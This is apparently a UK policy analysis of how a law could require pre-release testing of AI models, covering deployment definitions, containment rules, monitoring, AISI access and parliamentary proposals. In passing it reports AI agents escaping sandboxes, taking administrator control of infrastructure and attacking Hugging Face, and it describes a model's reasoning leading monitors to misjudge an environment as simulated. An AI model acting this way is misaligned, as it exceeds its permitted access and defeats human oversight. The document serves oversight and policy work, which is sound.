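Tests before internal deployment should focus on propensity and containment, because staff may give a model access to code and computers that no customer could reach, often without the filters that customers get. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure. Resistance to jailbreaks matters less at this stage because the users are employees whom the company can identify.

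Just before a model is released to customers, its safeguards are in their final form, so the developer can test them properly. If the developer has already tested the model's capability and propensity, it needs to repeat those tests only where the final version differs from the one it tested.

Test results become less reliable after release, as attackers find new jailbreaks and users build better tools around the model. Ordinary use also produces evidence that no test before release can supply. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

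### A definition of deployment

AISI's incident report refers to systems deployed inside AI companies, to trusted partners and to the public. A legal definition could cover all three by treating a model as deployed when its developer lets any person or system use it for a purpose other than training or evaluating that same model under the Act's containment rules.

Under this definition, the developer deploys Kestrel when its engineers start using it to write the company's software. Using Kestrel to help build its successor also counts as deployment, because the purpose is to train a different model. Lending Kestrel to AISI for testing does not count. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A duty to test before release would apply to Model 2 only if Anthropic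 released it. A duty based on the wider definition would apply as soon as staff used Model 2 for ordinary work, but not while a small team was only studying it.

The reference to containment rules keeps the training exemption from becoming too broad. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company ran these chats without the filters for eleven months, until April 2026. If the contractors were helping to train or evaluate the models, an exemption for that work without the reference to containment rules would have covered all of those chats. With the reference, the company would keep the exemption only if the contractors worked under the required controls.

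### A definition of material change

A change is material if a competent tester would expect it to alter the result of a required test. The definition has to cover changes to the tools, instructions and safeguards around a model as well as to its weights. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Moving the same model from production software to a bare research set-up could presumably make it far more dangerous.

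**A silent weekly update.** The developer adjusts Kestrel's weights slightly each week without announcing it. Anthropic's three discarded days of training show that a short period of training can change a model's behaviour, so the law can't ignore small updates. But a full test every week would be excessive. The developer could run a short automatic test on each update, and a full test once the score had moved by a set margin.

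The law must specify which earlier version's score the developer compares the new score with. Suppose Kestrel's success rate on cyber tasks rises by 1 percentage point a week and the margin is 5 points. If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, it never has to run a full test, even though the rate would rise by 52 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, a full test is due in week five.

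The short test also needs enough attempts. If Kestrel succeeds about half the time, then with 100 attempts on each version, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A rise of at least 5 points would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in four. With 1,000 attempts on each, the standard error is 2.2 points, and a rise that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 80.

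**A new tool connection** is material if it lets Kestrel take a kind of action that the tested version could not, such as sending messages, spending money or running code. Adding a second calendar program to a model that already manages one would not count. If a customer makes the connection, the developer has changed nothing, but it should have tested that kind of connection in advance if it sold the model for such use. Rules for products such as medical devices may put a separate duty on the customer.

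Removing a safeguard is always a material change, but the developer needs to repeat only the tests that depended on that safeguard, because the underlying model's abilities stay the same. Strengthening a safeguard should not require testing first, so that a developer that discovers a serious jailbreak can block it at once and test the fix afterwards.

If one request in a million gets past Kestrel's safeguards, a price cut that raises use from ten million requests a day to a hundred million raises daily failures from ten to a hundred. A repeated test would still find a rate of one in a million, so no new test is due, though the developer should reconsider its monitoring. The exception is a test that gives the attacker a budget in pounds. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success and the budget buys ten attempts, giving an 18 per cent chance of at least one success.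 If the price falls by nine-tenths, the same budget buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to 87 per cent. The developer can calculate this from its old results without running the model again.

The developer would make most of these judgements itself, so it should have to keep a dated record of every change and why it did or did not treat the change as material.

### Containment rules

Because the tests themselves caused harm, a duty to test needs to come with a duty to contain the models being tested. Anthropic's August post is close to a first draft of that second duty. In it, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and to check the sandbox before every evaluation. Before starting, they should have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and confirm that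 the task is solvable. The prompt should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, and a live monitor should end any run that breaks them.

Checking the connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's own incidents. AISI would have needed the live monitor and clearer instructions. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, though the rule about solvable tasks might have helped. That evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the unsolved ones.

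A British Act should also require that, when an agent gets out of its sandbox, the tester stop all similar runs until it can explain how the agent got out. Anthropic's list has no such rule. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after taking the compromised service offline, when the leaders of its response did not know about the message board.

The containment rules would have to apply from the start of any training in which the model uses tools, because OpenAI's first warning came from a training run. They should also make one organisation responsible for each test environment, since Anthropic and Irregular had each misunderstood the arrangement. The same rules would apply to AISI and independent testers, who also have to keep intruders out. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

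These rules would reduce the risk but not remove it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### One-off tests, monitoring and incident reports

Anthropic admitted that its one-off checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real.

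Continuous monitoring can catch problems that a test was not designed to find, but only if somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI's tool raised its alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the run continued. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of its incidents, the ones that review a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

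Incident reporting has the best record of the three so far. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI made its announcement voluntarily, and if it hadn't, Anthropic might still not know about its own break-ins.

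The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers in September what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has its own incident provisions, but a testing Act would need to define incidents so that developers report them early enough to be useful. OpenAI might have had nothing to report before 11 July if developers had to report only serious harm to outsiders. A duty to report whenever a model reached a network it was barred from could have arisen around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. METR has called for independent investigations after such incidents, and The Decoder reported that narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts quickly.

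Monitoring and reporting can't replace tests before release, particularly for open-weight models. Once anyone can download Kestrel's weights, the developer can't see most of what people do with the model, so the law would have to rely much more heavily on the tests done before the weights were released.

### The cost of waiting

If the Act made every developer wait 60 days for testing before release, and Kestrel were unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, British hospitals would go without it for those 60 days while criminals used whatever other models they could get. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents like the ones that hit Hugging Face, and has called for defenders to make more use of AI. A fixed waiting period would also treat a minor new version the same as a large advance.

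There is little public evidence on how long pre-release tests take, and the available dates come from outside reviews and investigations. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version it reviewed. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, about ten weeks after the end of February. The Hugging Face investigation took six days on site, and the report came out four weeks after the first visit. The intervals to publication include time for drafting and redaction, so the examinations themselves probably took less time.

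Running the tests can be much quicker. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a tester can carry out many runs at once. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, but a tester can build a range before a new model exists. A few weeks therefore looks feasible for a well-prepared tester, although no published record of pre-release tests confirms this.

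AI companies have accepted delays of two weeks or more when they thought the risk justified it. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. These pauses are weak evidence about a legal duty, because each company chose when to stop and for how long, but they make it harder to argue that any two-week delay would be intolerable.

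A deadline for the tester would work better than a fixed waiting period. The developer could release the model as soon as it had completed the required tests, and the state tester would have to finish its own work within, say, 30 days. That period should start only when the developer has supplied the model and the necessary information. Otherwise, a developer could use up the tester's time by handing them over late.

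The law could also allow vetted defenders early access to the model. Anthropic already gives some early partners models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work. Early access would count as deployment under the definition above, so the capability and propensity tests would be due beforehand, but the test of public safeguards could wait until general release. The partners would also need containment rules, because the July incidents involved models with the same kind of safeguards removed.

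## Access to models and powers to inspect

A deadline for the state tester is of little use unless the developer must give it access to the model. That access can range from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself. As of early December 2026, British law gives AISI no right to access beyond what a customer can buy.

### Levels of access

If AISI wanted to examine Kestrel, it could ask for any of six kinds of access.

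| Access | What a tester can establish | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, meaning an ordinary account after release | How the finished service responds, and whether known jailbreaks work on it | Nothing that customers don't already see |
| Early interface, meaning the same service before release | The same, in time for the developer to fix faults | The abilities and timing of an unannounced product |
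| Safeguards removed | What the model can do for someone who gets past its defences | A dangerous tool, which the tester must protect |
| Reasoning records | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it suspected a test | Text that a competitor could use to train a rival model |
| Training information | Whether test answers or dangerous material were in the training data | The company's methods, and possible legal claims over its data |
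| Weights | How easily further training restores a missing ability or strips out a refusal | The entire product |

A public account is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If one request in a million gets past Kestrel's safeguards, a tester needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Ordinary accounts also have usage limits, and a company may suspend a user who keeps asking about nerve agents. A legal right of access would therefore have to allow a high volume of requests and protect the tester's account from suspension.

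When a tester gets early access to a model, the developer can keep changing the model after the testing ends. The tester needs to know which version it tested, and at present it has to rely on the developer for that information. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help to verify companies' claims about how they develop and run AI. This kind of verification might one day confirm that customers are using the model AISI tested.

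"Safeguards removed" needs a careful definition. The developer can switch off Kestrel's classifiers for one account, but it can remove the refusals only by supplying a different version of the model, trained to answer everything. If the developer only switches off the classifiers, Kestrel may decline tasks it could do, and its score will understate the danger.

Reasoning records are the text that many models write while working towards an answer. Companies often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could train on the full version. If Kestrel's records describe the situation as an exercise, a tester has good reason to discount its good behaviour. But the records can leave out things that influenced the model.

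The weights carry the greatest security risk. If Kestrel has 50 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, the whole model is 100 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it indefinitely without safeguards. The tester can avoid holding a copy by working on the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to, or by sending experiments for the developer to run on its own machines. But then the developer can see what the tester is looking for and record the questions. This is a problem for AISI's private question sets, which are valuable because developers have not trained on them.

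An Act could match the access to the type of test. Capability tests would use the version of the model without safeguards, safeguard tests would use the finished service, and propensity tests would also use the reasoning records. Few tests of a closed model should need the weights. Access to the weights matters more for an open-weight model, and the security objection is weaker because the developer is about to publish them.

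### The record of voluntary access

At Bletchley Park in 2023, the leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing, but the agreement had no legal force. Reports in 2024 said that AISI had not received some new models before their release. In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. Naming companies needs no new law, but it puts some strain on a relationship based on goodwill. AISI's Trends Report, published in 2025, did not identify the companies whose models it covered.

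Access improved after that, and by July 2026 Narayan was citing it as the main achievement of the voluntary system. In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model.

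Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a more modest aim than testing every frontier model. It may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it works only if AISI chooses which models to leave out, and leaving out Mythos 5.1 was not its choice.

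On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, says Politico's sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of securing American systems before the models went to allies.

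The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the American review of that model had already finished. Business Standard describes the request as a change of policy. Either way, Washington asked for British testing to be delayed and did not rule it out. But it set no public limit on the delay, and a test that starts after release can't inform the decision to release.

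British officials played down the effect. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. He mentioned talks at the United Nations and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered leading developers. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

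The statement did not say that testing had resumed, although several newspapers had by then reported an interruption. "Retain" implies that AISI never lost its access, and the only model Narayan named belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. He did not mention Mythos 5.1 or say whether Washington had withdrawn its request. AISI's published results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI, at least, has continued to cooperate.

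### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has so far put its AI proposals into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 regulations requiring providers of essential services, such as energy and drinking water, to protect their computer systems. Westminster Brief's record of a Lords debate lists the main additions: data centres above a certain size, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized firms that run other organisations' IT. Regulators would also gain powers over certain critical suppliers, and regulated companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

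Training a general-purpose model does not put a company on that list. A developer could come under the bill if it ran a large data centre in Britain, or if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier, for instance to an energy company.

The bill's ordinary duties are also about protecting a company's own systems. A regulator that designated Kestrel's developer could ask whether an attacker could shut down the service that a power station relied on. It would have much less basis under those duties for asking whether Kestrel could help an attacker break into another power station, which is what a dangerous capability test measures.

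MPs and peers have tried to add AI to the bill in several ways.

| Proposer | Proposed change | Access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Spencer, Conservative MP, February | Incident reports would say whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to the sector | None, though the regulator would learn of the failure |
| Alex Sobel, Labour MP, May | Regulations could let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency | None |
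| Lord Clement-Jones, Liberal Democrat peer | Ministers would have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres | None |
| Lord Tarassenko, crossbench peer | AISI would have statutory powers | Possibly a right to the model |
| The government, October | Ministers would have a power concerning AI incidents | Information after an incident, and on a wider reading the power to require tests |

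Spencer's amendment to clause 15, which covers incident reporting, would have applied even where someone had limited or prevented the damage, so it would have captured some near misses (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). An amendment from Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, would instead have narrowed the clause by replacing "capable of having" with "likely to have" (UK Parliament's August list).

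Sobel's new clause shows how much the bill leaves to ministers. Under the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, the campaign group that backed the clause, regulations under section 29 "may confer" the shutdown powers on the Secretary of State. Had Parliament passed the clause, ministers would still have had to write those regulations before the powers could be used. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the plan, and that a data centre could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court.

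The government rejected the Clement-Jones version. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports the official reasons, which are that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt a British off switch but much weaker objections to a right to inspect, because AISI's findings about a model stay useful wherever else the model is running.

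Lord Tarassenko's amendments, numbers 12, 85 and 86, came closest to a statutory testing regime. Mondaq links them to statutory powers for AISI and traces them to the Hugging Face attack. AISI's powers would matter more than its statutory status, because Parliament could give it a legal name and a duty to publish reports without letting it demand access to models. Published accounts of the government's October clause describe a power for ministers and mention none for AISI, which suggests that Lord Tarassenko did not get the powers he sought.

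### The October clause

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. In his statement a week earlier, Narayan had said the government was considering how companies could identify and report near misses, and how others could learn from AI incidents.

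Commentators disagree about what the clause would allow. Smith reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that did not comply. Miller's reading is narrower. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, he writes that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

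Smith argues against the clause, while Miller, the chief technology officer of HelmGuard, thinks the bill requires too little of businesses. Their accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers a wide power to make regulations and the government is describing only the first use it has in mind. The law would then allow inspection and compulsory testing, but developers would not have to accept either until ministers had made the regulations.

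A month before release, Kestrel has caused no incident, so on Miller's reading the government could not use the clause to see the model at all. It could ask questions once Kestrel had attacked somebody, and the answers might help to prevent another attack. On Smith's reading, ministers could order a test before release, if the regulations allowed it and covered Kestrel's developer.

The words "loss of oversight or control" would also cause arguments. They fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment meant to hold them. They fit Anthropic's incidents less clearly, because the company had left the internet connection open by mistake and the models were carrying out the exercise they had been given. Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. In the Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah asked what sort of incident would fall under the clause,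 and the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter. Miller says that reporting near misses would remain voluntary, so companies might not report them.

Smith's main complaint was that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Monday 26 October as what she expected to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. She was a little too pessimistic, since MPs debated the bill again after the Lords added the AI clause. But the minister struggled to find an example, which supports Smith's broader point. Parliament is being asked to approve a power before anyone has explained how ministers would use it, and will have almost no opportunity to amend the regulations.

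Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute had instead criticised the government for doing too little. Responding to Narayan's announcement, she said the October pledges contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. ITPro reported her comments on 13 October, a week before the clause appeared. The clause meets part of her criticism because it would create a new power, but it sets no date for using that power, and developers would have nothing to comply with until the secondary legislation arrived. The clause could therefore give ministers too much discretion, as Smith argues, and still do too little to ensure that models are tested.

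A narrower definition would help with both complaints. The Act could specify which developers ministers may inspect, what level of access they may demand and on what grounds, and leave the choice of tests to regulations. Developers will also want to know where their information might go. According to Telecompaper, the government has proposed limiting international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States.

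By September the bill had reached report stage in the Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The Commons had passed it earlier in the year, so the later Commons debate that Miller describes was about the Lords' changes. That debate is normally the last substantial step before Royal Assent. The bill had not become law by the end of November. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, which reports on Burnham's evidence of 30 November, says only that the government plans to pass it, and IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" the following day.

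### Voluntary and compulsory access

The argument that voluntary access is not enough has five premises:

1. The state needs to test dangerous models itself, before release.
2. Under a voluntary system, a developer can refuse access or limit it.
3. Some developers will refuse in cases that matter.
4. The state has no adequate substitute for the test it misses.
5. A legal duty would produce access where a request had failed.

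If all five are true, Britain has a strong reason to legislate.

The government accepts that the state needs its own tests. Narayan said in the October statement that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks of their products. Ministers also describe the system as voluntary, so a developer is free to refuse.

The evidence that developers will refuse access when it matters is weaker. It consists mainly of Mythos 5.1 and the reported American request, and AISI did receive many other models. Anthropic may also have been following the US government's wishes rather than its own. Even so, the voluntary system does not guarantee access. Whoever made the decision, AISI missed a model that was important to test, because Mythos models have been among the strongest at attacking networks in AISI's own tests.

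The substitutes for a British test have gaps. The US government could share its own results, and British officials say the two countries work closely together, but Britain would then depend on what the US government chose to test and share. AISI could buy access to many models after release, but that would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which British customers could not buy. A model can still endanger Britain even if it is not sold there.

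The main disagreement is about whether compulsion would work. The answer depends on what is preventing access, as the American request shows. If a company is reluctant, a legal duty changes its incentives. If its own government has informally asked it not to cooperate, a British duty gives it a respectable reason to do so anyway. But Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Faced with both an order like that and a British duty, a company would have to choose which country's law to break, and an American company would probably obey American law.

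Narayan replied in his July evidence that AISI gets access because developers find its staff useful, and that ministers should not put this at risk. The argument has some merit. A company that wants AISI's help may lend engineers, explain odd results, supply a version of its model that does not refuse requests, and give months of notice before a new model. If it were acting under a legal order, it might send only what the order lists, through its lawyers and at the deadline.

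A law compelling developers to provide access could reduce the number of flaws AISI finds if it made them less cooperative. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have one model with one serious flaw. AISI finds the flaw 60 per cent of the time when the developer cooperates fully, and 40 per cent of the time when the developer does the legal minimum. If nine developers cooperate voluntarily and one refuses access, AISI can expect to find 5.4 flaws. If a new law leads all ten to do only the legal minimum, AISI can expect to find 4. Compulsion would still do better if the flaw in the withheld model were more than four and a half times as serious as each of the others.

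If the nine instead go on cooperating and the law affects only the one that refused, AISI can expect to find 5.8 flaws, more than under either of the other arrangements. This is the argument for a reserve power, which the government would use only after a developer had refused a reasonable request. The EU's power to demand access to a model is a similar fallback.

The calculation assumes that a reserve power would not damage relations with the nine developers. Ministers have given no evidence that it would, and British experience in other sectors gives some reason to think it would not. Banks talk to their supervisors constantly, even though the supervisors can compel them to answer. Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority can already require some companies to carry out tests. An important difference is that many AI developers could leave the country more easily than banks could.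 But developers also benefit from AISI's work, and an Act of Parliament would not end that benefit.

Some people in industry want to go further. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should not need developers' permission to see what data goes into their models, and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Applied as a general rule, this would give the state training information about every model, including many that pose little danger, and each disclosure would put the companies' most valuable secrets at risk. A reserve power could require less disclosure. Ministers or a regulator would name the model, state the concern and choose the lowest level of access that could resolve it, and the developer could ask a court to review the order.

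The government could have used such a power when Mythos 5.1 did not arrive. It might have secured a test if Anthropic was free to provide one. If American law forbade Anthropic to provide one, AISI's access would still have depended on the negotiations in New York and at Dumfries House.

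## Who tests and who decides

An Act that gave the state a right to see Kestrel would have to specify who could use that right and for what purpose. People often use "the tester" to cover four roles that different bodies could hold: running the test, checking the developer's own test, setting the acceptable risk, and deciding on release.

Suppose a test shows that novices complete a difficult stage of a cyber-attack 30 per cent of the time with Kestrel's help and 20 per cent without it. An engineer can measure both figures, and a reviewer can check whether the developer gave Kestrel suitable tools and enough attempts. But neither can tell from the figures whether a 10-point rise is tolerable, given Kestrel's benefits to hospitals and software firms. Once that is decided, someone has to apply the decision to Kestrel, perhaps with some results missing and the launch two weeks away.

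As of early December 2026, the developer runs most of the tests, sets its own safety threshold and decides whether to release the model. AISI runs some tests by agreement, but no British law requires anyone to check the developer's work. Developers told MPs in the autumn that they would not release unsafe models, but according to SCL the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). No British official had the legal power to require a longer delay.

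AISI has avoided the last of these roles. It said early on that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The Commons science committee was uneasy about this in 2024 and wanted AISI to publish which models it had tested before release, a summary of the results, and whether it had asked for changes. In an April 2026 written answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan still described the institute's job as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

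### The candidates

| | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Capacity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | None from its own commercial interests | Complete for its own model, but little access to state secrets about weapons | The largest | To its owners and the courts |
| AISI | Strong on security, thinner on discrimination | Independent of developers, but part of the government | Needs developers' consent; works with the security agencies | About 15 models a year up to October 2025 | To Parliament, through ministers |
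| New regulator | Would have to recruit it | A statute could protect it from companies and ministers | A statute could grant it | None at first | To Parliament and the courts |
| Accredited private evaluator | Varies by firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Set by contract, unless a statute gives it more | Can grow with demand, but hires from the same pool | To its client and the body that accredits it |

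The developer has to run many of the tests, because nobody else could test a new checkpoint every two days or an unannounced update every week. AISI is the better choice for tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or on which the developer has a reason to want a low score. Private firms can also run tests, but outsourcing can introduce new mistakes, such as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access.

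The developer can't check its own test. Checking mostly consists of reading records, repeating a sample of the runs and asking the developer difficult questions, so private evaluators could do much of it, and AISI could reserve its staff for the most dangerous models.

Technical expertise matters much less in deciding how much risk is acceptable. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), points out that even specialists disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Someone the public can remove from office should decide how much danger to accept in return for a useful product.

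Whoever decides whether a model can be released needs legal authority and some protection from pressure. If a minister made each decision personally, the developer, its customers and possibly the White House would lobby the minister. A regulator applying limits set in advance could resist that pressure more easily, and the developer could challenge the regulator's decision in court.

### *Guardrails for growth*

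The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee divides the roles in much the same way. It held the first hearing of its inquiry on 13 October 2026 and ordered the report to be printed four weeks later, on 10 November. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from the companies, then from AISI and senior officials. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, complained on the UK Parliament website that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

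The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee presents safety as a condition of economic growth. It argues that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the year's incidents have damaged that trust. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, which is the top of a wide range. The estimate doesn't show how much of that gain depends on testing, and the committee's argument about dangerous models doesn't rely on it.

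The report identifies ten gaps in the British framework. The right-hand column gives the committee's remedies, mostly as SCL summarises them.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Limits set by ministers, using evidence from AISI |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator that can require it |
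| Weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment | A regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No required safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments of high-risk systems, with independent scrutiny |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator with power to intervene |
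| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and remedies for individuals |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

Under this scheme, ministers decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI gives them technical evidence. A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, enforces the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems must support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators access. Any material change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use requires a new assessment.

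The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". This is the best reason for its scheme. If AISI tells Kestrel's developer that the model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer's view currently prevails. More or better testing by AISI would not change that.

The report also calls for a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Mondaq expects the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest. On that timing, the bill would be unlikely to become law before 2028, and the regulator would open after that.

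### *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*

The Joint Committee on Human Rights took much longer. It launched its inquiry in July 2025 and published its report on 14 September 2026, after ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The report's examples are mostly of people harmed by a particular use of AI, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

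The Joint Committee on Human Rights traces many of these harms to the companies that build the systems. It wrote that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to find the fault. Regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to the committee's press release, reposted by WiredGov as *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

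The committee's main proposal is an AI Bill that would apply to every sector and sort systems and models by risk, with lighter duties for the safer ones. High-risk systems could need approval before release or deployment, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence, meaning reasonable checks to prevent unacceptable harm to human rights, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk.

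Some uses of AI would be illegal regardless of test results. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) lists subliminal techniques, emotional inference, the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. The details would follow a public consultation.

The bill would create a single independent oversight body. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes it as the central place to raise concerns about AI, with powers to monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and impose sanctions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for this body to be a new regulator, so the role would not simply go to AISI, which the committee discusses under another heading. How the new regulator would work with existing ones is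 a separate and large question.

The Information Commissioner's Office was less convinced of the need for new law. It told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. This is useful evidence about data protection, but it has little bearing on weapons or cyber-attacks, which data protection law doesn't cover.

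### Where the committees differ

Both committees want an AI bill, a new statutory regulator, and duties on the companies that build AI as well as on those that use it. A government that accepted both reports would still have to choose between them on several points.

The two committees disagree most clearly about who sets the limits. The business committee gives that role to ministers. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said a single regulator should "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. Under his committee's plan, Parliament would set the risk categories in the Act, but the regulator would write the codes of practice, which often determine how much a duty requires. This plan gives more protection against a minister who relaxes a limit to please an investor, while the business committee's plan makes it easier to know who is to blame.

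Under prior approval, a high-risk system stays off the market until an official approves it. In the business committee's scheme, as SCL describes it, the developer must produce an assessment that outsiders have scrutinised, and the regulator can delay or forbid deployment. If an overworked regulator does nothing, Kestrel stays off the market under prior approval but can be released under the committee's scheme. The choice therefore matters most in a new regulator's first years, when it is likely to have too few staff.

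The difference partly reflects the kind of risk involved. Prior approval works best for a known use, such as ranking job applications, where an official can ask about the pass mark and the people it affects. The business committee is more concerned with what a frontier model might do whoever uses it, or in the laboratory before it is sold. Its proposed regulator could intervene during training and testing, whereas approval at release would come too late to control risks at those stages.

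The human rights committee gave the government two months, until 14 November 2026, to respond. The government does not appear to have published a reply by early December. Its reply to the business committee is due around 18 January 2027. Burnham gave evidence on 30 November but did not answer either report or commit the government to a regulator.

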